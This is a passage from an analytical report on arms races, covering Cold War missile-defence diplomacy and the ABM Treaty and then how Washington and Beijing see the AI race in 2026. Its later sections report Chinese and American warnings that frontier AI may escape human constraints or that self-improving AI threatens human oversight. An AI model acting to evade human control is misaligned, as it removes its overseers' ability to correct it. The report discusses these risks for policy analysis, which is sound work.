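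By counting a rival's weapons, a government can sometimes learn about the rival's payoffs as well. Ellsberg was struck less by how few missiles the Soviet Union had than by how many more it could have built. It had passed up its only chance to gain a first-strike advantage with missiles, which was hard to square with the belief that it was bent on world conquest. His inference is reasonable but not certain, since a government that wants to dominate its rival may still forgo a weapon because it is expensive or unreliable. Germany, for example, did not build an atomic bomb in 1942, though its intentions were not peaceful.

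### The cases nobody remembers

These cases don't show that governments usually misread their rivals. People write books about the German bomb and the missile gap because the fears turned out to be wrong. They write much less about governments that judged a rival correctly and acted sensibly.

Famous cases could make misreadings look much more common than they are. Suppose governments misread 20 of every 100 contests, and half of those errors become famous, but only one in forty correct readings does. History books would then contain ten errors and two correct readings. A reader would conclude that governments are wrong more than 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

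A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that warns against mistaken sprints for new weapons similarly concedes that not all such sprints are mistaken, and that some mistaken ones do no harm. *Are you really in a race?* gives the naval competition over Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s as a possible case of correct intelligence about a rival. Its list of errors also includes a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when the United States expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had only 30 of the bomber in question in 1956. A list compiled to illustrate mistaken races cannot show how common they are. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose the contests before knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every forecast that one country's intelligence services made about a rival's weapons over twenty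 years and checking each against later records.

Houghton's history describes how American intelligence feared a German atomic bomb that was not coming, then was far too relaxed about a Soviet one. Experts agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Houghton blames the government for breaking up its wartime atomic intelligence organization and rebuilding it slowly, which left analysts to guess. A habit of doubting every claim that a rival is racing would have helped with Germany but made the mistake about the Soviet Union worse.

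## How rivals came to share a view of a danger

In June 1967 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether missile defences protected people or drove the arms race. Five years later they signed a treaty that nearly banned such defences. A Soviet premier had said in 1954 that nuclear war would ruin both countries, but he had to retract the statement, and the two governments did not say it jointly until 1985. Enough records are now public for historians to ask how far the treaty and the joint statement reflected a change of mind.

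### The argument at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to build an American one. The White House's record, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, lists the people he consulted, including the military chiefs and science advisers to three presidents. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that defences would drive the arms race, because a country that saw its rival building them would add missiles to be sure of getting through. Both countries would then spend a great deal without becoming safer.

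Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, already knew this argument. In London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary had asked him to consider a mutual halt. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would prompt the other to build new offensive weapons. But he was astounded by a philosophy that he thought amounted to "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences, and that any money saved by giving them up would go into offensive weapons.

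In June, Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara made his case over lunch. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race, which was roughly what McNamara had just offered. Johnson repeated the offer that afternoon. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences. He added that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, but did not get a date.

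Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later attributed some of this to misunderstanding. An American letter from Moscow that August, posted by the National Security Archive, reports his private view that Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin alone. The large audience had inhibited McNamara, and the lunch ended before he had finished. Dobrynin also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which military officers could raise technical objections that a diplomat could not answer.

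McNamara and Kosygin disagreed about what counted as racing. McNamara thought a new interceptor escalated the arms race because the rival would respond with more missiles. Kosygin thought a country showed restraint when it defended itself without adding offensive weapons, so an American offer to forgo defences sounded to him like a plan to race more cheaply. Two governments that disagree in this way can both promise restraint and each believe the other has broken its promise.

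The argument also served Kosygin's interests. The Soviet Union was ahead in deploying defences but still had far fewer long-range missiles, so a halt to defences alone would have favoured the United States.

### From Glassboro to the treaty

That September, McNamara gave a speech against the "mad momentum" of the arms race, but the United States went ahead with a limited system aimed at China. In 1968 Moscow suddenly agreed to discuss limits on nuclear weapons and on defences against them. A broadcast of the time, published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, gave McNamara the credit.

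By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, Richard Nixon was president, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not share McNamara's view that both countries should be able to retaliate so that neither would have reason to strike. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a May 1969 memorandum in which Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest". A ban would have made it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike, and Kissinger feared that this would weaken a president's resolve in a crisis.

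Nixon and Kissinger wanted an ABM system called Safeguard, partly to protect missile fields and partly as a bargaining chip. Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and in August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate.

In April 1970 American negotiators proposed, as one option, that each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from Congress. The Soviet delegation liked the idea. As the National Security Archive explains, Soviet leaders had concluded that an ABM race was not in their interest, and the offer let them keep the system around Moscow.

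Kissinger spent more than a year trying to get out of his own proposal. The Americans asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, then three, then two. In August 1971 he admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He needed to keep asking for them because the administration had already asked Congress to fund them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two missile-defence sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Kissinger told Congress that June that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. McNamara had made the same argument, and Kissinger may have come to believe it, but it was also the most respectable reason he could give for a treaty that Congress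 had nearly forced on him.

### Futile or counterproductive

According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*, American physicists tried in the 1960s to convince senior Soviet physicists that missile defences would be futile, because simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would start a race between defence and offence. In the terms used for AI, the first claim is that the racing advantage, d, is very small, and the second is that the shared cost, c, is large.

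A change in either belief can stop a race. If a state that puts c at 1 learned that the new weapon barely worked and lowered d from 2.4 to 0.5, it would come to prefer mutual restraint without becoming more afraid.

Both governments had good evidence that the defences were futile. The CIA noted in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had sharply cut its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it saw that a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. Burr also describes a January 1971 report in which two of Kissinger's staff estimated that, in the worst case, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more of the United States' 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defence would.

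There is less evidence that Soviet leaders came to see their own vulnerability as useful. For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials soon after the Cold War. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, told him that the Soviet Union never embraced vulnerability as desirable. Hines points out that Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator and historian who thought Moscow had accepted mutual deterrence, relied mainly on published sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats. Those diplomats and Soviet military experts used different Russian words for deterrence. The shared view may therefore have been stronger among negotiators than in the General Staff.

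In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that a community of American specialists worked out the theory of arms control, that the American government chose it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on direct contact between scientists. In *Unarmed Forces*, he concludes that such contacts were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

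Scientists on both sides argued for limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* describes talks in 1964 in which American scientists proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, relied for advice on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in ABMs. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited the ABM Treaty and five other agreements to proposals from Pugwash, a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs that Joseph Rotblat helped to found. His report, quoted in slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, is useful evidence of what Soviet participants believed, but he was judging the success of his own work.

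The timing could equally mean that military and financial interests moved Soviet leaders more than the scientists' argument did. Three years after the 1964 talks, Kosygin could recite that argument but still rejected it. Moscow agreed to negotiate when it was catching up in missiles and its defences were proving disappointing. Cost mattered too, since Kosygin admitted in London that ABM systems were very expensive. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967*, a NATO paper, suggested that Soviet leaders might also have learned from the missile gap, when their own boasts had left them worse off.

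Scientists probably mattered most as judges of what the technology could do. Leaders who wanted to save money needed someone they trusted to tell them they were giving up very little. If the interceptors had worked well, a theory about the benefits of vulnerability probably would not have persuaded either government to stop.

The two sides also didn't have to agree on the treaty's purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once.

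### Would civilization end, or only capitalism?

In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that a third world war would destroy world civilization. Time's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to Soviet readers, whose leaders had always told them that a new war would destroy only the capitalist system. Within weeks Malenkov told the Supreme Soviet that any aggressor would be crushed. Time also reported that in the same session Nikita Khrushchev, the party secretary and Malenkov's rival for power, predicted that war would end in the collapse of capitalism.

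In a decision of February 1955, published by the Wilson Center, the party condemned Malenkov's warning as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". It objected that such views did not help mobilize the public against imperialist plans for nuclear war. Malenkov lost the premiership that month, although the decision also attacked his economic policy and Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting him gone. A Soviet official who privately agreed with Malenkov now had good reason to keep quiet.

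Western governments missed or discounted the change. A NATO (1954) assessment from that spring found no sign that the Soviet Union's "basic hostility to the Western world" had softened. This may well have been correct, but a hostile government can still believe that a war would destroy it. Anyone looking only for friendliness would have missed that belief, which was more useful to know about.

At the party congress of February 1956, Khrushchev dropped the doctrine that war between capitalism and socialism was inevitable. This was a smaller step than Malenkov's. Khrushchev argued that the socialist countries had become strong enough to deter an attack, so he was revising what he expected the West to do. He did not say in public that both systems would perish if deterrence failed.

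Mao Zedong objected even to the caution that this doctrine implied. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he said that if the worst happened and half of mankind died, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. Historians disagree about how literally he meant this. He may have wanted to show the Americans that nuclear threats would not work on China, and when China tested its own bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Soviets took his 1957 remark seriously. It added to their doubts about helping China build a bomb, and they withdrew that help in 1959.

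### What Soviet leaders learned in private

The Soviet government kept saying in public that socialism would survive a nuclear war, while its own researchers were finding the opposite. In June 1968, the head of the leading missile research institute told a meeting attended by the defence minister that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Officials suppressed such findings to protect morale.

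In 1972 Brezhnev and Kosygin took part in an exercise that simulated an American first strike killing 80 million Soviet citizens and destroying 85 percent of the country's industry. Danilevich, who was there, told Hines that Brezhnev trembled when an officer asked him to press a button to retaliate, and that he kept asking his defence minister for assurances that it was only an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990.

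This recollection came twenty years later, but it fits the other interviews. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that American analysts overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Soviet leaders feared using nuclear weapons. The secrecy that protected Soviet morale therefore also kept American officials from learning of a belief that would have reassured them.

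### Geneva and the cuts that followed

Ronald Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In November 1985 he and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, included the same words in a joint statement at Geneva. They also promised not to seek military superiority.

The statement made it common knowledge that both leaders had endorsed these words, but not that either had changed his plans. Seven months later, the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) still described Soviet doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption", meaning a strike against an enemy who is about to strike. The CIA believed that Soviet planners thought the first massed strike could be decisive and might win the war.

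Gorbachev had tried to show restraint before Geneva. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington refused and dismissed the offer as propaganda, since the Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it liked, as it did in 1987.

Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to dismiss. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 of them and the United States about 850, and each let the other's inspectors watch. A year later, at the United Nations, Gorbachev announced he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

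Hines's interviews help explain why these cuts were convincing. By the mid-1980s the General Staff thought it could win a war in Europe quickly with tanks and other conventional forces, while its SS-20 missiles deterred NATO from using nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty removed the SS-20s, and the withdrawals took away some of the tanks. This would have been a serious loss for a government that planned to attack Western Europe, but a much smaller one for a government that wanted only security. The cuts therefore revealed far more than the Geneva statement, by the standard of a costly signal.

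### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land. Soviet scientists ran similar models. If the results were right, an attacker could ruin its own country even if a perfect first strike prevented retaliation or a perfect missile defence stopped it. This is as close as nuclear strategy comes to the mutual-suicide view.

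Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus for him to act. But the shared formula cannot have come from it, because Reagan used the words twenty months before the paper appeared, and Soviet leaders had seen estimates of the ruin a nuclear war would cause since at least 1968. Vitalii Tsygichko, a Soviet military analyst, told the same interviewers that his colleagues had discussed such climatic effects years before American scientists wrote about them.

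Environmental arguments could still persuade someone who did not fear retaliation. In the early 1980s, according to Danilevich, the Cuban leader Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line, including possible nuclear strikes on the United States. After Soviet experts explained what the fallout and other ecological effects would do to Cuba, he stopped asking.

In 1986, other researchers calculated that the cooling would be much milder than first estimated. Leaders in both countries already expected a nuclear war to be catastrophic, so the research most likely gave them another reason to believe this, one that scientists from both sides could state in public.

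### Economic strain and advice from scientists

The Soviet economy was in trouble by the 1980s, and many American officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted only a breathing space. Economic strain made military cuts attractive but did not guarantee them. Kosygin had already complained at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes and could not meet every request. Growth also slowed under Brezhnev, but military production continued. Hines reports that factories kept turning out obsolete weapons because Brezhnev avoided decisions that would upset the managers of the arms industry.

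Economic strain also does not explain which weapons Gorbachev gave up. A government that only needed to save money could have scrapped its oldest equipment first and refused foreign inspectors. The strain probably made American observers slower to trust him, because a hostile government that was short of money might also have cut its forces.

Scientists had a more specific influence on Gorbachev's response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a 1983 plan for missile defences based partly in space. An American president was now defending missile defence on moral grounds, as the Soviets had at Glassboro. Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War* describes studies led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev, which recommended that Moscow not copy SDI because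 countermeasures would be much cheaper.

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This fits Evangelista's account well, because the scientists supplied an alternative that the arms industry had no reason to propose. But their advice appealed to Gorbachev partly because it was cheap to follow, so their influence is hard to separate from the effect of a strained budget.

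### The case that both sides kept competing

Sceptics think the shared language hid a contest that barely changed. Hines found that Soviet leaders pursued nuclear superiority even after they reached rough parity with the United States. They considered parity unstable because greater accuracy or a new technology could quickly upset it. By their estimates, improvements in accuracy and other factors had roughly tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. They believed only a clear lead would make them safe, but they still felt unsafe after gaining one in some areas.

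This counts against the idea that parity itself led the two sides to relax. Hines's interviewees did not regard equality as a stopping point, though equal numbers may have made it easier to sign a freeze, since neither country had to accept an inferior position on paper.

Hines concludes that the Soviet Union would probably have kept building weapons even if the United States had cut back, because the arms industry wanted to keep its factories busy and the leadership wanted superiority. Moscow copied American technology, but domestic politics largely determined how many missiles it built. A conciliatory gesture can do little to slow a build-up driven mainly by the rival's domestic politics.

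Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They pointed to its accurate multiple warheads, its refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and its poorly protected missile silos, which seemed to make sense only for missiles meant to be launched first. American war plans did contain an option to pre-empt a Soviet attack. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that even after the ABM Treaty, those plans included massive strikes on the defences around Moscow.

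Brendan Green argues similarly in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s doubted that mutual vulnerability would last and kept looking for an advantage. Arms control suited them because it restricted competition in numbers of weapons, which Congress was unwilling to pay for, and moved it towards accuracy and other technology in which the United States was ahead. On this reading, the ABM Treaty was partly a way to compete more effectively.

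The interviews have weaknesses. Retired officers may have exaggerated their fear of the United States to justify what they built, and those who disliked the arms industry may have exaggerated its power. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the research, was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet arsenal. But Hines found support for his account in lectures from the Soviet General Staff Academy and in a military journal that was secret at the time.

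An advantage on paper was also not necessarily usable. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) examines the American fear that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most land-based American missiles. Podvig argues that even if it could have, the result of such an attack was so uncertain that the capability probably could not have produced real political gains.

### Agreement about war but not about weapons

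The sceptics' evidence is compatible with the Geneva statement, because the statement was about fighting a nuclear war and the evidence is mostly about preparing for one. A government can be certain that nobody would win such a war and still want more weapons than its rival, either to deter an attack or to get its way in a crisis.

The plans for pre-emption show another limit to the agreement. Soviet leaders did not want to start a nuclear war, but for much of the period their military preferred striking first to waiting if an American attack seemed certain. This is a stag-hunt view of war, whereas the formula of 1985, read literally, implies the mutual-suicide view. The difference matters because a false alarm is far more dangerous when both countries plan to pre-empt. But Kosygin, who had argued for missile defences at Glassboro, forbade even discussion of pre-emption, and Brezhnev renounced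 it around 1980.

The ABM Treaty was a narrow agreement too, and it worked within its limits. For thirty years neither country built a national missile defence. The treaty did much less to slow the race in offensive weapons, since both countries put several warheads on each missile. Kosygin was at least partly right when he predicted in 1967 that money saved on defence would go into offence.

Even the narrow agreement depended on circumstances. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because President George W. Bush was more worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea than about a race with Russia. Russia still considered the treaty a source of stability. American leaders remembered McNamara's argument but thought it applied to a different contest.

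In January 2022 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed, in the words Reagan and Gorbachev had used, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five were modernizing their nuclear arsenals, and this time no government backed the words by giving up weapons it valued. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert.

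## How Washington and Beijing see the race

Historians of the Cold War can compare what leaders said in public with what their governments wrote in secret. For AI, only the public statements are available so far, and most of them fit more than one of the views described above. Leaders' statements show what they want some audience to believe. Official plans are better evidence of what a government has decided to do, and spending and export controls are better still because they require it to give something up. Companies' statements reveal their own aims, which their government may not share.

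Opinion surveys are the weakest guide to how the two governments see the race. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index published the following year, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Yet China's leader, not the American president, is the one calling for tighter control.

### The American case for racing

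The Trump administration set out its policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, an action plan that treats AI as a contest for global dominance. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It proposes lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. It also addresses the dangers of AI, recommending that the most capable models be tested for national security risks and that research on how to control AI be funded. But the plan contains no offer to slow down if China does. Like the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, it compares winning with losing and leaves out the case in which both sides hold back.

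Trump himself has been blunter, saying that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Shortly before he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026).

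These remarks carry some weight as evidence. In the models above, every state does better if its rival holds back, so a government that plans to race has a reason to sound cautious. Trump did the opposite. He may have been speaking to investors and voters, or taking a bargaining position, but he was probably not trying to lull Beijing into holding back.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took part in the talks with Chinese officials, reportedly thinks that if the United States loses AI to China, a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. This paraphrase comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a set of interviews with experts on China. A government that shares Bessent's view will put the racing advantage, d, very high.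 Sheehan doubts the claim and reports that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

### An American call to slow down

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused it and its competitors of gambling with people's lives. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, which argued for slowing how fast AI capabilities improve. Its main proposals, as listed in *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), were that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, and that democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

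Amodei also argued that China should not become the dominant AI power, according to the International Business Times article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). His position is close to the stag-hunt view, but he also wants to keep a lead while everyone slows down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stricter regulation that month.

Ferguson, a historian, distrusts how quickly people agreed. He thinks rational decisions become least likely when everyone starts talking about an issue, and he calls the decision to slow down "nonrational". His warning about haste is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is. A more direct objection is that the head of a leading company can gain from rules that keep competitors from catching up. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, agrees that alarm is warranted but argues that it will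 achieve little unless China is "properly scared" too.

Both governments at first treated the alarm as a trick. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Each side took a proposal for joint restraint as a plan to make it stop alone. Since they were reacting to the same warnings, they cannot both have been right about who would benefit.

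### What Beijing has said

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen. The phrase commits China to very little, since a government can want to control its AI and still develop it as fast as possible.

In *How to Address the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published on 16 November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. It adds that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. In this report's terms, Qing Yuan is describing a shared catastrophe cost, c.

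According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a burst of progress, a looser sense, and that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But on 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning word for word in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

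The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to inequality between countries. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The essay blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for making AI a security issue. It calls for firm red lines and room for industry to experiment, but never proposes slowing down. It suggests that governments start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Officials who expected to lose control of AI soon would be unlikely to start there, though Qing Yuan reasonably argues that rival blocs do not trust each other enough for a broad agreement and that small projects might build that trust.

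Beijing's complaint about export controls is perhaps more revealing than the warning. Beijing wants the controls lifted, which suggests that it worries more about falling behind than about the pace of AI, or that it regards the controls as an American attempt to win. A government that feared the pace above all would have mixed feelings about a chip shortage, since the shortage slows at least one competitor.

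Other Chinese writers have discussed the danger openly. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, asked in a party theory magazine in August whether humans could keep their place as masters of the world. He leaves the question open in *Answering the Questions of the Age on AI Development* (Tang, 2026), but expects relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another better. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September report by the Global Times, a state newspaper, on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Some of the Chinese press dismissed the American warnings that same month.

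### Whether China is running a different race

Many analysts think Beijing is competing to spread AI through its economy rather than to build superintelligence. Sheehan points to the "AI+" plan, China's biggest AI policy of recent years, which promotes AI in manufacturing, scientific research and many other fields. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in August 2025 and wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) cites scholars who describe the Chinese approach in similar terms, as frugal innovation, self-reliance, or state control of how the technology spreads.

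The difference matters because a country that expects to benefit from AI whoever invents it has less to gain by being first. If Beijing expected the loser to receive 8 instead of the 2 in the RAND example, its d would fall from 2.4 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If both governments then put the shared loss from a catastrophe at 1, Beijing would see a stag hunt, while Washington would see an arms race if it still put d at 2.4.

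However, some Chinese laboratories appear to be pursuing AGI or superintelligence. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that the company Moonshot has the same goal. Alibaba had already announced its plan for superintelligence.

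Some Chinese researchers also want recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. By June 2026, Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this field, as Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies. The company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, considers it a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

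These statements refute the claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI. They are weaker evidence about the government, and founders who need money have a reason to sound ambitious. The LessWrong post suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of software. Qian thinks each country pictures a future built on what it already has, and so may fail to recognize what the other is building. If human-level AI arrived gradually, a country that was behind would have time to catch up, so a government could support work on AGI and still put d quite low.

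Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American companies and then use the results. A laboratory that thinks this way will probably underestimate the danger its own work adds. Officials in Washington can also see this way of saving effort as an attack. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were trying to steal American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

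Spending also does not settle how each government sees the race, because the same data centre can train a frontier model or run software for factories. Chip purchases are a little more informative. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy from Nvidia under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would have a strong reason to buy every chip on offer, so China's restraint suggests that it expects a longer contest. However, a government that feared losing its supply mid-race would also develop its own chips, and Bessent had a reason to play down the value of the H200s.

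In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is partly a story told in the West. He wrote that Americans described China as a determined competitor for superintelligence with little evidence that Beijing had entered such a race, and that this story could help start one. The ambitions of Chinese laboratories make his claim about the lack of evidence weaker than it was in 2025, though it still holds fairly well for the Chinese government. American rhetoric does not explain all of those ambitions, since DeepSeek already said it wanted AGI when it began in 2023.

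The figures above strengthen his second point. Suppose Beijing puts c at 1 and d at 0.6, then accepts the American belief that the winner will dominate the loser. Its d rises to 2.4, and it moves from the stag-hunt view to the arms-race view without changing its mind about the danger. American officials who insist that the winner will take everything may therefore be giving China a reason to race.

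### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would start talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks as the first under the Trump administration. Officials met in New York the weekend before the September summit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

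At the September summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

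The American and Chinese records use different names for the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, which the administration said both sides had agreed to use. The Chinese State Council and the state news agency Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "AI" in sentences nearly identical to the White House's. The new name is easy to misread, because an agreement on "super intelligence" can cover an ordinary chatbot and need not concern systems that far exceed human ability.

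Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only detail, in a television interview (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). He said both leaders thought humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

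Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, keeping the American term for the last of these.

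| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Dialogue (September) | next round by November | next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | agreed | agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails" | no mention |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: humans always involved | no mention |
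| Human control (November) | Bessent: for military decisions | Xi: for AI in general |

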